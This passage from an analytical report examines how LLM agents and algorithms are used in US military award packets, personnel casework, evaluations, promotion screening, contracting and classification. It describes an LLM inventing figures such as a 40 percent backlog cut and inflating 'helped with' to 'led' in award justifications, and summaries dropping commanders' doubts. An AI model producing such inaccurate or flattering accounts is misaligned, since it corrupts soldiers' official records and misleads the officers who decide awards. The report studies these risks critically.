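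Neither the program nor the LLM can decide the last condition, because the unit commander has to recommend the soldier, based on personal knowledge as well as the records. For the Army Good Conduct Medal, the Department of the Army states that a soldier has no right to the medal until the commander approves it. A punishment on file does not automatically rule a soldier out, because the commander has to consider what the soldier did and when. A program that rejected everyone with a punishment would look correct, but it would deprive some soldiers of a medal their commander would have approved.

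### Collecting the evidence

For a merit award, the nominator has to show what the soldier did. The evidence comes from the nominator's own notes, past evaluations, unit reports and the personnel record. An agent with permission to read these could fill in the soldier's details on the form, find documents that mention the soldier and arrange them by date for the nominator to use as evidence.

An agent can easily collect the wrong material for an award packet. It may pull records for another soldier with the same surname, or credit one sergeant with the work of a whole section because the report names only the sergeant. It may also include achievements from the soldier's previous post, which can look relevant in a search but usually don't belong in the packet. Under the Department of the Army's *AR 600–8–22* (2025), the current edition of the regulation, an award for meritorious service covers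 only the time the soldier spent under the command recommending it, except at retirement.

At a webinar in May 2026, the Air Force's most senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, described experiments in using AI to automate the preparation of promotion and award packages, according to the news site Aviation A2Z. Wolfe stressed that AI would organise the material to give the people deciding cleaner information, and would not select anyone. The site gives no results. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military-Specific AI Tools Aim to Ease Admin Workload*, which also covers Wolfe's remarks, mentions only the screening for promotion boards, so the work on awards may be small.

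Airmen can also buy help for themselves. The magazine describes AI Cowboys, a startup led by Michael Pendleton, a retired senior master sergeant. It charges $29 a month for access to about 450 agents, including some for performance briefs and award forms. The agents are not part of any official programme. Pendleton says that users' data stay on their own devices and that command-level or sensitive work needs an authorised system. Drafting an award is a routine writing task, but the draft contains somebody else's personal information, so it is not clear whether it needs an authorised system. The commander who receives the packet cannot tell whether a tool produced it, or which one.

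### Drafting the justification and citation

The nominator must now turn the evidence into a justification for the commanders and a citation for the soldier. This is the step LLMs are most obviously suited to. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, wrote in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that leaders across the armed forces were using ChatGPT and similar tools to write awards and evaluations.

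Suppose a lieutenant tells an agent that Sergeant Park ran the motor pool, cleared a backlog of broken trucks and was good with new soldiers, and asks it for an Army Commendation Medal justification. The draft may include a 40 percent cut in the backlog and twelve soldiers mentored, though neither number was in the notes. An LLM generates text that is likely given its training and instructions, and military award justifications are full of numbers. Asking for more "impact" makes an invented number even more likely.

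The lieutenant may notice the error, or may vaguely remember that the backlog fell a lot and leave the 40 percent in. The commanders further up are unlikely to catch it. According to the Department of the Army, supporting documents are optional for the Bronze Star and every lesser award, so the justification may be the only evidence they see. Once the approval authority signs, the invented number is part of Park's official history.

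Exaggeration is harder to catch than invention. "Helped with" becomes "led", and "the section's inspection" becomes "Park's inspection". Each change looks small, but together they can result in a higher medal for an ordinary year. They can also take credit from the soldier who did lead.

The agent's builder can prevent some of this by requiring the agent to attach a line from the notes or records to every claim. Ordinary software can then highlight any number in the draft that isn't in the source material. Where the notes are vague, the agent should leave a gap and ask how many trucks there were. These measures work much better against made-up numbers than against flattering verbs, which only somebody who knows Park can judge.

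Uniform wording is a smaller problem. If every officer in a brigade uses the same agent with the same instructions, the justifications will tend to sound alike, and an approval authority will find it harder to tell an outstanding soldier from a competent one. The loss is mainly in the justification, where a nominator used to be able to write something specific, since citations were formulaic long before LLMs.

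I would worry more about what the nominator never writes down.

The best reason for Park's medal might be the evenings Park spent coaching a private who was about to fail a course. No database records those evenings, but a lieutenant may remember them while struggling with the form for an hour. If an agent produces three finished paragraphs in ten seconds, the lieutenant has little reason to keep thinking. The agent could help by asking the lieutenant questions before writing, such as what Park did that another sergeant would not have done.

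The human process also has serious faults. Burke's first award for moving to a new post arrived by mail two years late, and the citation was plainly another officer's with Burke's name put in. A mediocre AI draft that the nominator had checked would have been better. According to Burke, many leaders copy achievements from one award or evaluation into another, though few admit it. Some awards never get written. The Department of the Army says a merit recommendation normally has to enter official channels within two years of the act, so a soldier can miss out on a medal if a busy officer keeps putting it off.

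Burke still objects to handing this work to AI, because leaders who use it mostly for personnel matters give subordinates the impression that they are not a priority. An AI-written citation that nobody has read probably does give that impression, but so do a copied citation and a medal that arrives two years late.

Drafting help could also make awards fairer. If two sergeants do equally good work, the one whose captain writes well has the better chance of a medal. Burke thinks that Army writing was bad to begin with and that LLMs excel at cleaning it up. If the other captain supplies the facts and an LLM writes the sentences, reviewers can judge both sergeants on what they did.

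This argument is convincing about the prose, but less so for a captain who writes badly out of indifference, since that captain is unlikely to check the draft either. In Burke's experience, ChatGPT can produce a "70% product" from nothing within seconds, but it is best at perfecting work that is already 95 percent done. For awards, the 70 percent draft is dangerous because it is good enough to pass review. It is safer for the nominator to write down the facts first, however clumsily, and for the LLM to improve the wording afterwards.

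### Checking and routing the packet

The finished packet then needs a check against the regulation. Fixed rules can do most of this, such as checking that every field is filled in, that the dates fit the soldier's assignment and that the soldier is not flagged. Commanders may not recommend a flagged soldier for a decoration, although a general can waive most flags for retirement and length-of-service awards.

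An LLM is more useful for finding duplicates. The Army allows only one decoration for the same act or period of service. If Park received a medal in March for returning 14 trucks to service, a September packet that cites Park for "revitalising fleet readiness" may be about the same trucks. An LLM given both citations will probably connect them, whereas a program that compares words will not. The LLM should show a clerk the two passages side by side and leave the packet open, because the one-decoration rule also has exceptions. For example, a Guard soldier may receive a state award and an Army award for the same act.

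Routing is harder to automate than it looks. Each commander on the way up may recommend a higher award, a lower one or none, but the packet must still reach the approval authority. An agent that treated a major's "recommend disapproval" as final would stop an award that only someone more senior can refuse. If the soldier has changed units since the service being recognized, the packet must go through the commanders who were in charge at the time, so an agent that looked up the current commander would send it to the wrong unit.

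The Army expects commanders to decide most award recommendations within 60 days of the date the recommendation was started. If an agent doubles the number of nominations, the colonel who decides them has twice as many to get through in the same time.

Two systems that speed up this part of the process seem to be ordinary software, since neither one's published description mentions an LLM. The Air Force's myDecs Reimagined handles six decorations, including the service's commendation and achievement medals. According to the Department of the Air Force's *DAF streamlines awards process*, nominators name the approval authority when they draft the nomination, choose who else should see it and follow its progress on a dashboard. The software also runs quality checks that base personnel office staff used to do.

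In June 2025, the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, rolled out a tool for processing its civilian employees' performance awards, which are cash, time off or a pay increase. The tool replaced a ten-year-old process based on spreadsheets. That August, Russell (2025) reported in *DLA revolutionizes performance award processing* that average processing time had fallen from 100 days to 45 and that the agency had already recovered nearly 22,000 working hours. These are the agency's own early figures, but they describe results, unlike Oklahoma's projections.

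The tool calculates how much money each manager may award, and a senior leader can approve the awards for a whole organisation with one signature. This suggests that much of the gain came from removing handovers and repeated approvals. Medals need more individual attention than bonuses, so the Army could not approve them all with one signature, but it could copy the dashboard and the automatic calculations.

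### The decision and the record

The approval authority receives the packet with lower commanders' recommendations, and can approve the award, approve a lesser one or refuse. An agent might reasonably summarise a thick packet for the authority. If it also suggests a decision, it does part of the job the regulation gives to a person. Even a plain summary can mislead, since it may repeat the invented 40 percent and leave out a commander's doubts.

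After approval, somebody has to enter the award in the soldier's record. An agent could prepare the order from the signed form, and the likely errors are small, such as wrong dates or a second award entered as a first. The Air Force's myDecs system enters the decoration automatically as soon as the approval authority signs. The base personnel office now concentrates on advice and audits instead of reviewing every transaction. Lieutenant General Caroline Miller, the Air Force's personnel chief at the time, said this put "trust and responsibility" back with the approval authority.

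Processing the award with an agent removes a queue, along with the last clerk who might have noticed something odd. That is reasonable while nominators write their own justifications. If they paste in LLM drafts, an achievement the LLM made up can enter a permanent record without anyone outside the chain of command looking at it. The automated quality checks would help only if they compared the text with evidence, and the published description does not detail what they cover.

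An agent with read-only access could be useful after an award is signed. The Army issues only a memorandum, not an order, for the Reserve Components Achievement Medal, and the 2024 regulation makes the soldier responsible for making sure the medal appears in the record. An agent could compare approved memoranda with personnel records every month and give the S-1 a list of medals missing from the records. If the agent listed a medal by mistake, a clerk would waste a few minutes looking up a medal that was already there.

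## Personnel casework and promotion screening

A soldier whose medal is missing from the record first asks the unit's personnel office, the S-1. Questions that the unit cannot settle go to the Army Human Resources Command (HRC) at Fort Knox, Kentucky, as do questions from veterans, who no longer have an S-1. HRC also runs the boards that choose soldiers for promotion and command. The Army has announced AI tools for both kinds of work. A sergeant wrongly excluded from a board can miss a promotion, which is more serious than the week a veteran may lose to a wrong answer about a form.

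### Answering questions and handling cases

In August 2026 Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, announced that HRC would be the first part of the Defense Department to use its newly authorised AI agents. According to Salesforce's *U.S. Army Human Resources Command Deploys Agentforce* (2026), the agents will answer routine questions at any hour, summarise case histories, look up policy and help to route cases, while specialists will still decide benefits and other sensitive matters. Most of the agents' work is reading and drafting. Routing comes closest to fully agentic work, if the software moves a case along without a person.

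The agents were not yet working when Salesforce announced them. In the headline, the company described HRC as deploying them, but nearly all of the text is about what they will do, and it mentions savings "before a single Agentforce agent is deployed to production". Neither Salesforce nor the Army appears to have announced a start since then. In January, Salesforce (2026) had also described HRC as "deploying" a system that would give 3,000 HRC staff their own AI support agent.

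The Army has promised less. In MeriTalk's *US Army leverages AI to transform military HR services*, Major General Hope Rampy, commander of the Army's Human Resources Command (HRC), outlined plans for a new website with a chatbot, as well as call-centre software that follows each case through the command. When the website opened in January, Sherwood (2026), in *HRC Unveils Modernized Website to Improve Soldier Experience*, reported that it was easier to navigate and gave quicker access to information, but did not mention a chatbot.

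Salesforce's authorization, like GenAI.mil's, is at IL5 and concerns the protection of data. According to DefenseScoop's *Salesforce previews plans to deliver newly authorized ‘AI agents’ across DOD*, executives suggested that the company had to confirm it had disabled Anthropic's models, because of the department's legal dispute with Anthropic. Otherwise, they said, the platform can work with any model. HRC could therefore change models, and the agents could then answer the same questions differently, so HRC would need to check them again after each change.

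Salesforce's figures are hard to reconcile with each other or with the Army's. Riis (2021), in *Army Service Center assists veterans, retirees, families with human resource inquiries*, reported how many enquiries the service center of the U.S. Army Human Resources Command (HRC) answers in a year. In a 2020 briefing, HRC counted soldiers' daily contacts with the career managers who handle their assignments. The table converts all these figures to monthly totals.

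| Activity | Published figure | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, emails and visits to the service center, 2021 | over 600,000 a year | about 50,000 |
| Contacts with career managers, 2020 | about 8,300 a day | about 250,000 |
| HRC cases, 2026 | 600,000 a year | 50,000 |
| Agent conversations, projected | over 55 million a month | over 55 million |

Salesforce also reports more than 1,500 cases a day, which fits the 600,000 a year. The figure of 55 million conversations fits neither number, because it would mean about 1,100 conversations for every case.

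Salesforce's release describes the 55 million as a projection for the agents "at full scale". But MeriTalk reported that Kendall Collins, who runs the company's government business, told reporters that HRC "is managing 55 million conversations per month". That can hardly be true, since HRC's service center handled about 50,000 enquiries a month in 2021.

HRC serves 9.2 million soldiers, veterans, civilian staff and relatives. Somebody may have assumed that each of them would talk to an agent six times a month, which would make 55.2 million conversations. That seems unlikely for a veteran who only rarely needs a copy of a discharge paper. Alternatively, Salesforce may count every message as a conversation.

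The projected saving of $6 million a year is more believable. It comes to $10 a case, or about $2,000 a year for each of HRC's 3,000 analysts and personnel specialists. Military Times' *Pentagon ready to deploy AI agents for admin tasks* (2026) credited the saving to the agents, but Salesforce attributes it to the Digital Front Door, the case-management platform the agents will run on. The saving is supposed to come from less manual processing, better routing and the closure of old systems. Salesforce has not published a separate estimate for the agents.

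The quality of the answers is harder to predict. Military Times cites an early review of the commercial product by Ryan Von, who writes for a publication that covers Salesforce. Von found the demonstrations promising but suggested that the AI did best on routine, keyword-based requests and struggled with personalised recommendations. Personnel questions can look routine but depend on a person's record. A sergeant who asks when the next promotion board meets needs a date from a published list, but if the sergeant asks whether a course from an earlier enlistment counts, somebody has to check the file. An agent that answered the question about the course with the general rule might be wrong, and the sergeant might skip a course that the board requires.

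HRC might never find out that an answer was wrong, because its records would show a question answered at first contact. In 2021 the service center settled 75 percent of enquiries that way. If agents take the easy questions and leave staff the hard ones, the agents' rate should be higher than that and the staff's lower, even if the quality of the work hasn't changed. Rampy wants to ask soldiers how they felt about the service as well as measure how fast it was. That would catch rude or useless replies, but a soldier who has just received a clear, friendly and wrong answer will probably give it a good score.

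The Army's personnel and pay system, IPPS-A, may get an agent. In October 2025 the system's project manager, Colonel Matt Paul, told Army Times and other reporters about a planned pilot that would start with a help desk in the mobile app. Later, a soldier might ask for leave, answer a few questions and end the conversation with "an approved leave form". Paul did not know whether the pilot would get that far. If it did, approval would be the difficult part, because approving leave is the supervisor's job.

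Two smaller chatbots have narrower jobs. One, Staff Sgt. Star, answers Army recruiters' questions about regulations and waivers from a library of documents that its developers maintain. It had about 12,000 authorised users in July 2026, and the Army expected up to 28,000 by November, according to Dietz (2026), in *AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting*. Some authorised users may never have opened it. A recruiter who handles waivers every week is more likely to spot a wrong answer than a widow asking HRC about a benefit for the first time. The developers plan to let Star perform tasks, which would raise questions about permissions that mostly don't arise when a chatbot only answers questions.

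The Marine Corps chatbot is still a prototype, built by a team at a hackathon in late October 2026 to help Marines and their families find things like childcare and gyms. Officials now want to put it into production. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moving new chatbot prototyped at recent hackathon into full production* that the designers also planned for messages from people thinking of suicide. A check runs before the message reaches the LLM, and if it detects such a message, the app shows text written by the Corps's suicide-prevention staff. Fixed text is sensible here because the LLM doesn't generate the reply. However, this safeguard depends on the check recognising the message, which is harder when somebody only hints than when they write bluntly.

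### Drafting evaluations

The Army's annual evaluations numbered about 54,000 for officers and 256,000 for non-commissioned officers (NCOs), the Army's sergeants, according to a 2020 HRC briefing. In his Small Wars Journal essay, Crispin Burke writes that overloaded leaders often put off counselling, awards and evaluations first, and that many evaluations are late as a result. Raters who use an LLM finish their evaluations sooner.

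As with awards, an LLM can make up for a rater's bad writing. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led HRC's innovation cell, found cases where a rater's poor writing had put an officer at a disadvantage with human reviewers.

Late evaluations often start with skipped counseling. A rater is supposed to counsel subordinates every quarter, and those sessions should supply the facts for the report. Burke, in Small Wars Journal, cites a 2015 study in which many leaders skipped the sessions and made up the dates. A rater who has done this has few notes at the end of the year, but an LLM can easily write a convincing report from them. Burke also observes that managers in private companies use chatbots to avoid the discomfort of giving honest feedback. That discomfort is sometimes useful in an evaluation, because a rater who writes the criticism personally has to decide whether it is fair.

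Promotion board members usually don't know the candidates, so they compare what other people have written about them. An undated Army training packet, hosted by CommonAccessCard.info, says that boards should consider the whole file and that the written comments are expected to weigh most heavily. It points out that five or ten reports contain the opinions of ten or twenty rating officials. When that many people at different posts independently describe a captain as outstanding, the board has good reason to believe them.

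Shared prompts weaken that evidence. IrregularChat Wiki's *Evaluation AI Prompt*, a community page, offers templates for the senior rater's comments on an NCO. The rater fills in a template, adds the soldier's achievements and asks the LLM for comments that fit the space on the form. The page tells raters to check and tailor the result. But its method includes giving the LLM examples to imitate, so senior raters who have never met may produce comments with the same structure and similar praise, and their agreement would come partly from the template.

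Boards also lose the information in faint praise when an LLM rewrites raters' comments. Suppose one senior rater writes that a captain "will do well in positions of greater responsibility", and another writes "the best of the eleven captains I rate; promote now". Both comments are positive, but an experienced board member knows that the first rater is not enthusiastic. An LLM asked to strengthen the first comment will produce something much closer to the second, and it may leave out the comparison with other captains or invent one.

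The form has one protection against this. A senior rater may put no more than 49 percent of the officers in a group in the top box, however well the comments are written. If the comments all start to sound alike, boards will probably rely more on the box. This is hard on good officers in small groups. A senior rater with three captains can put only one in the top box, and the second, who might have come first in a larger group, depends on the comments to make that clear. The senior rater should therefore write the comparison personally and use the LLM, if at all, to shorten the rest.

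### The intelligence officers the algorithm left out

Software has been scoring these comments since at least 2023. That July, HRC used a machine-learning algorithm to draw up invitations to the Command Assessment Program, a five-day assessment for officers who want to command a battalion. In earlier years, eight boards read the files, and the process took six to eight weeks. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* (2023) reported that HRC ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, checked the list on Friday morning with the officers' branches (specialities such as infantry or military intelligence), and sent it to the general by about two that afternoon.

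The model was a random forest, which runs each case through many decision trees and combines their results, rather than an LLM. Major Tom Malejko, the data scientist who led the work, trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations, whereas VECTOR, the soldier-built tool, apparently had no board data to learn from. For each evaluation, the model used the senior rater's comments, the senior rater's box and the rater's box. Malejko chose a fairly simple model so that the team could see why it gave a particular score, and found it almost as accurate as more complex ones.

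The algorithm's score was within half a point of the human score for 96.4 percent of evaluations. Neither DefenseScoop nor the Army's account on DVIDS, the military's media service, gives the scale's range, so it is hard to tell how much half a point matters.

One year, the algorithm left out military intelligence officers who should have received invitations, because of the wording used in evaluations in certain branches. People had to restore more than 30 officers to the list. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reported that Rampy described the error at an Army conference in autumn 2025. The year before the conference, people had to add only a handful of officers, and MeriTalk put the recent number at fewer than five a year. Rampy attributed the drop to retraining the algorithm on newer evaluations.

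Rampy did not give the phrases that caused the problem, but it could have come from the training data. The algorithm learns which words tend to appear in evaluations that people scored highly. If most of those evaluations come from larger branches, it learns those branches' vocabulary. A report that praises an infantry officer for leading a company through a hard exercise contains many of those words. A report on an intelligence officer whose analysis changed a division's plan may be just as strong, but the algorithm was trained on fewer like it and may score it lower.

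An overall accuracy figure can hide this kind of error. Suppose intelligence officers wrote and received 5 percent of all evaluations, and the algorithm scored half of those far too low. It could still score 97.5 percent of all evaluations correctly. Random errors do less damage because an officer has several evaluations, and a score that is too high on one may offset a score that is too low on another. The errors in the intelligence officers' scores presumably all went in the same direction, so they added up.

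The reported start dates seem to conflict. DefenseScoop described the 2023 run as the first and reported just over a dozen changes to the list. If 2023 was the first run, the year with more than 30 changes came later, and the algorithm got worse before it improved. However, Rampy said in 2025 that the Army had used such algorithms for four years, which would put the start before 2023.

The count of restored officers also includes only the missed cases that somebody noticed. In 2023 the branches had a morning to nominate an "up-and-coming" officer whom the algorithm had overlooked. That works for officers with a reputation, but an officer whom nobody in the branch office had in mind could have stayed off the list without anyone objecting. The fall in restored officers from more than 30 to fewer than five probably reflects a better algorithm, but it would also happen if the branches came to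 trust the list and checked it less. HRC could find out which by having people score a sample of the files that the algorithm rejected.

### Why hiding a trait does not remove it

Malejko's team tried to prevent unfair treatment by withholding the officers' branch, race and gender from the algorithm during training and using those details only to check the results for bias. The algorithm still left out intelligence officers.

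It did so because the text still indicated the branch. Words like "analyst" and "collection" suggest an intelligence officer almost as clearly as a label would. If the algorithm gives those words less credit, everyone whose evaluations contain them will lose points, even if it never identifies the branch.

Hiding the branch may even have made the problem harder to fix. An algorithm given the branch could learn that a phrase ordinary in an infantry report is high praise in an intelligence report. HRC could also compare officers only with others in their branch. This remedy has limits, because adjusting scores by race or gender would raise legal questions that adjusting them by branch does not.

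Names are a similar case. Removing them is worth doing because it prevents the algorithm from using them, but a "she" in the comments still reveals the officer's gender, and a history of particular jobs may too. Saling told DefenseScoop that women and minorities had weaker files on average than white men. She thought some of the gap might come from the branches people served in, since more white men were in infantry and armour and in prestigious command posts, but the Army had not yet studied how much. An algorithm trained to match human scores will tend to reproduce the gap, whether it comes from unequal opportunities, biased raters or something else.

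### Screening sergeants

The Army ended the Command Assessment Program in 2025 and went back to selecting commanders through boards, according to Task & Purpose's *Army ends Command Assessment Program*. It has extended the method to NCOs. At the same autumn conference, Rampy and Malejko, by then a colonel, announced a pilot to screen NCOs before promotion boards. Boards have to read thousands of records and rank every soldier in order of merit, including many who have no real chance of promotion. Officials want software to remove those soldiers at the start so boards can spend their time on the rest.

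The software checks whether a soldier meets the prerequisites, such as particular schooling or experience in certain posts, and scores the soldier's evaluations. It ignores names, branches and ranks. Officials called the system "naive", a word Malejko also used for the random forest in 2023, so it may well be a similar model. Neither Task & Purpose nor MeriTalk identifies it as an LLM.

Fixed rules suit the first job, checking prerequisites, because a soldier has either completed a course or not, and can produce the certificate if the record is wrong. Scoring evaluations takes judgement, and a soldier has no comparable document to disprove a low score. Malejko said that computers would screen people out on the "more discrete" criteria and leave the judgement calls to humans. That is a good principle, but "not competitive" is also a judgement unless it means only that the soldier lacks a prerequisite.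 The Army could keep to the principle by letting the software exclude soldiers only for missing prerequisites and using the evaluation scores only to decide which files the board reads first.

Malejko also said that people would take part in every step and could override the computer. But to override an exclusion, somebody has to look at the excluded file, and the pilot is meant to save people from looking at those files. The intelligence officers got back on the list because their branches knew who was missing. That is less likely to work for sergeants. According to HRC's 2020 briefing, each career manager for officers looked after about 280 people, while each one for enlisted soldiers looked after about 2,500. A manager with 2,500 soldiers will not know most of them by name and is unlikely to notice that a staff sergeant is missing from a list.

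LLM-written evaluations could also distort scores, because the scoring algorithm learns which phrases go with high scores and LLMs are very good at producing them. If raters in one brigade use LLMs and raters in another do not, the first brigade's sergeants may score higher for the same work. Yearly retraining will help the algorithm adapt to new wording, but it cannot recover differences between soldiers that the LLM-written evaluations no longer show.

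If the pilot succeeds, the Army hopes to extend the method to officer promotion boards, which would require new authority from Congress. Officials are also considering similar tools to find soldiers with unusual skills, such as a language, for particular missions. Missed cases matter there too, but a soldier loses much less by being overlooked for one mission than by being kept from a promotion board.

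### Preparing files without picking people

The Air Force has set a different limit on AI's role. The experiments that Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe described in May 2026 extend to officer promotion boards, where AI would prepare the files and people would still choose whom to promote. Wolfe had also set up an "AI Action Team" to look for uses and consider the ethics, and it grew from about 30 people to 100.

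Military Times nevertheless listed "promotion board screening and ranking" among the uses Wolfe had in mind. Screening would be much like the Army's pilot. Ranking is close to picking, because a tired board is likely to give the files at the bottom less attention. If the Air Force keeps to Wolfe's description, every officer's file will still reach a person, which makes mistakes easier to correct than under the Army's approach. A summary that leaves out an officer's best assignment would do harm only if nobody on the board opened the full record, so the Air Force should make sure boards have time to read it.

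## Staff reports, contract papers and the evidence for time saved

Much military paperwork concerns supplies, money and plans, and doesn't decide anyone's pay or promotion. Pentagon officials have made some of their boldest claims for AI about this kind of work, including that it can cut the work on a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. The savings may well be real, but the published figures rarely show how much time people spent checking the result or other offices spent correcting mistakes.

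### Reports to Congress

Congress requires the Defense Department to report on a long list of subjects, many of them every year. The number of required reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Staff typically collect figures and text from several offices, write a draft and circulate it for correction and approval.

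In June 2026 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that staff can load all the papers onto the AI tool and in five hours it drafts a report "that would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". Somebody must already have collected those papers. In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, Michael does not say who checks the draft or whether the five hours include the check.

An LLM can draft such a report quickly, especially if last year's version is among the papers. The 200-hour figure is harder to interpret, because staff who write the same report every year presumably start from the last one too, and the writing alone should not take them five weeks. If the figure also covers chasing other offices for data and getting approvals, Michael was comparing the whole process with the drafting step alone.

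Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told a similar story that April. A team that had lost staff owed Congress a report, and Glassman told it to use GenAI.mil and do its best. According to DefenseScoop, the team told him about a week later that this was "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman did not identify the report, and the team was praising its own work to the official who had told it to use the tool. The congressional staff who received the report would be better judges.

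People often defend automating these reports by saying that many repeat last year's text with new numbers and that hardly anyone reads them. Michael came close to making the first claim when complaining of having to report "every year on this thing". If both claims are true, 200 hours is far too much to spend on one report, and an LLM draft is good enough.

Congress oversees the armed forces partly through these reports, and a report that nobody opens for years can later matter. If a committee learns that barracks at several bases have had mould for a decade, its staff will go back through the old housing reports to find out what the department knew and when. The repetition in the reports helps them compare one year with the next. An LLM that reworded a definition, or smoothed over a change in how the department counted complaints, would make that comparison unreliable without making the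 report look any worse.

Both sides have a point, since the 1,400 reports surely include some that nobody needs. But if nobody reads a report, Congress could drop the requirement, which would save all 200 hours.

### Contract papers

The 418th Contracting Support Brigade at Fort Hood, Texas, began using three agents on 8 April 2026, about a month after Agent Designer appeared. Rodriguez (2026) describes their uses in *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support*. One helps with market research reports, which record which companies could supply something and on what terms. Another drafts performance work statements, which set out the results a contractor must deliver, and the third reviews those statements.

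Suppose a unit wants a company to clean twelve barracks. Its staff describe what they need, the drafting agent turns that into a work statement, and the reviewing agent lists anything that seems missing or against the rules. A contract specialist then has to correct the statement before it goes to bidders. Rodriguez does not describe this check, but only a contracting officer can sign the contract.

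Both units and the brigade's own specialists can use the agents. This is sensible, because a captain who writes one work statement a year is likely to write it badly. But the reviewing agent gives less protection than a second person would, because it runs on the same platform as the drafting agent, perhaps on the same model, and works from the same description. If the captain forgot to mention that the barracks need cleaning at weekends, neither agent can detect the omission.

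Rodriguez reports that the agents speed up the work and improve its quality, but gives no figures for either. The brigade can share the agents' instructions with other contracting offices, which can adapt them to their own templates. An office that adapts them would want to know how often the specialists at Fort Hood have to correct the drafts.

The Army Contracting Command is testing more specialised tools for requirements packages, which can run to hundreds of pages. A change on one page often has to be repeated on many others. If the order goes up from 400 laptops to 450, an old "400" in an annex can confuse bidders. The prototypes carry such changes through the whole package, and staff check the final version. Christ (2026) reports in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* that the prototypes can cut the time needed to complete a package from weeks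 to hours, or sometimes minutes.

The Army had used one prototype for two supply contracts by the end of fiscal 2025, and began wider tests at three contracting centers in January 2026. Two contracts are not much evidence for the claim that the tool cuts work from "weeks to hours", and the bidding and evaluation that follow take as long as before. But the tool may also save time that nobody has counted, because inconsistent packages lead to questions from bidders and sometimes to formal protests, and a consistent package could prevent those delays months later.

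### The Defense Logistics Agency's bots

*‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously at the agency. Most or all of them are almost certainly robotic process automation, which follows fixed rules. If they were LLM agents, they would be among the most important evidence about agents in military administration.

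Their number indicates that they are robotic process automations. Ten months earlier, Molinaro (2025) wrote in *LEAD-ing the future of logistics* that the agency ran "nearly 200 automations", some of them around the clock, and listed them under robotic process automation. The agency counted its AI models separately and had about 56 of them in development, testing or use.

The agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, made the same distinction in February 2026, saying that bots can do the work of more than a dozen employees but that AI systems are not yet completely trustworthy, according to Mahoney's *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality* (2026). A month later, in the Defense Logistics Agency's *A conversation with the chief information officer* (2026), Roberts described the "digital employee" as still to come.

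The agency does have projects that involve agents. GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Use AI to Boost Efficiency, Cybersecurity Under White House Mandates* describes work on chatbots that draw on roughly 24 systems to answer customers faster. *Agency Transformation Center to aid AI adoption, modernize operations* (Goulait, 2026) reports that Major General Stephanie Howard, the head of the agency's new transformation center, suggested in August 2026 that agents could run in the background and flag things for staff. The agency may have added an LLM to a few of the old bots since the spring, but it is unlikely to have rebuilt nearly 200 working programs in six months.

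*Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) describes bots at Weapons Support, one part of the agency, that take records from the agency's systems and use them to notify suppliers, route referrals, generate reports and retrieve proof of delivery. Skelton calls these workflows "rule-based". Employees who know the work build the bots and test them with good and bad inputs before release.

Weapons Support credits its bots with completing more than 75,000 records and saving about 18,000 hours. That is about 14 minutes a record, a believable time for a clerk to find a delivery receipt in one system and copy it into another. Molinaro gives an estimate of 300,000 hours saved a year across the whole agency, or about 1,500 for each bot.

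Those hours are evidence that bots following fixed rules save time. Somebody has to check an LLM agent's writing for invented facts, which is unnecessary when a bot only copies a delivery date. Calling the bots "agentic AI" credits LLM agents with savings that older software made, and might lead a commander to expect LLM agents to need as little checking.

### The classification pilot

Classifying information is also paperwork. Certain senior officials make "original classification decisions" about which kinds of information need protection and at what level. Other staff then mark their documents to match, and many choose a higher level than necessary as a precaution.

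On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). The trial is to start on a small scale within six months. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that if the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

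That phrase could mean that ACME is a searchable record of decisions officials have made, with AI helping staff find the one that applies. In that case, staff would give the software a document, it would suggest a marking, and a person would accept or change it. The phrase could also mean that the software would make some of the decisions itself, though Lawrence notes that these have historically been reserved for designated officials. The department did not immediately answer questions about which models it would use.

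An Air Force notice in August described a manual process with outdated guidance, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute a page, reading them would take about 2.3 million hours. The notice also asked companies to propose a system to replace this process, which suggests that ACME was far from finished two months before Feinberg ordered the trial.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. Wallin also worried that AI could misclassify information faster than people do. If the software marks a page too high, an ally may get it late or not at all, but if it marks a page too low, an adversary may read it, which can't be undone. Marking only one page in a thousand too low would be impressive for a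 clerk, but over the whole backlog it would come to 140,000 pages.

Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can sometimes work out a secret from several documents that are each harmless, a problem that checking single pages would not solve. A supply order, a travel claim and a training schedule might together reveal where a unit is going.

### Working out the net saving

The Navy has published a better method than most for counting saved time. In March 2026 its technology and data chiefs signed a memo that gives commands four steps, which GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition* sets out:

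1. Measure how long a routine task takes without AI.
2. Measure how long the same task takes with AI.
3. Check that the quality of the result is still good enough.
4. Log the saving in a central Navy portal.

The first step alone would improve most announcements about military AI, including the Oklahoma Guard's projected hours for award processing. But the order of the steps can skew the comparison. A petty officer who writes a maintenance summary by hand and then writes the same one with an LLM would be quicker the second time even without the LLM. Using two similar summaries would be fairer.

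The larger gap is between the third step and the fourth. A quality check may show that a draft is usable, but somebody still has to spend time on the check, and some mistakes will get through it. The saving that matters is:

**Net saving = old time − drafting time − review time − expected repair time**

Expected repair time is the chance that a mistake gets through multiplied by the hours needed to fix it. The time the work took before AI must also include review and repairs, because people make mistakes too.

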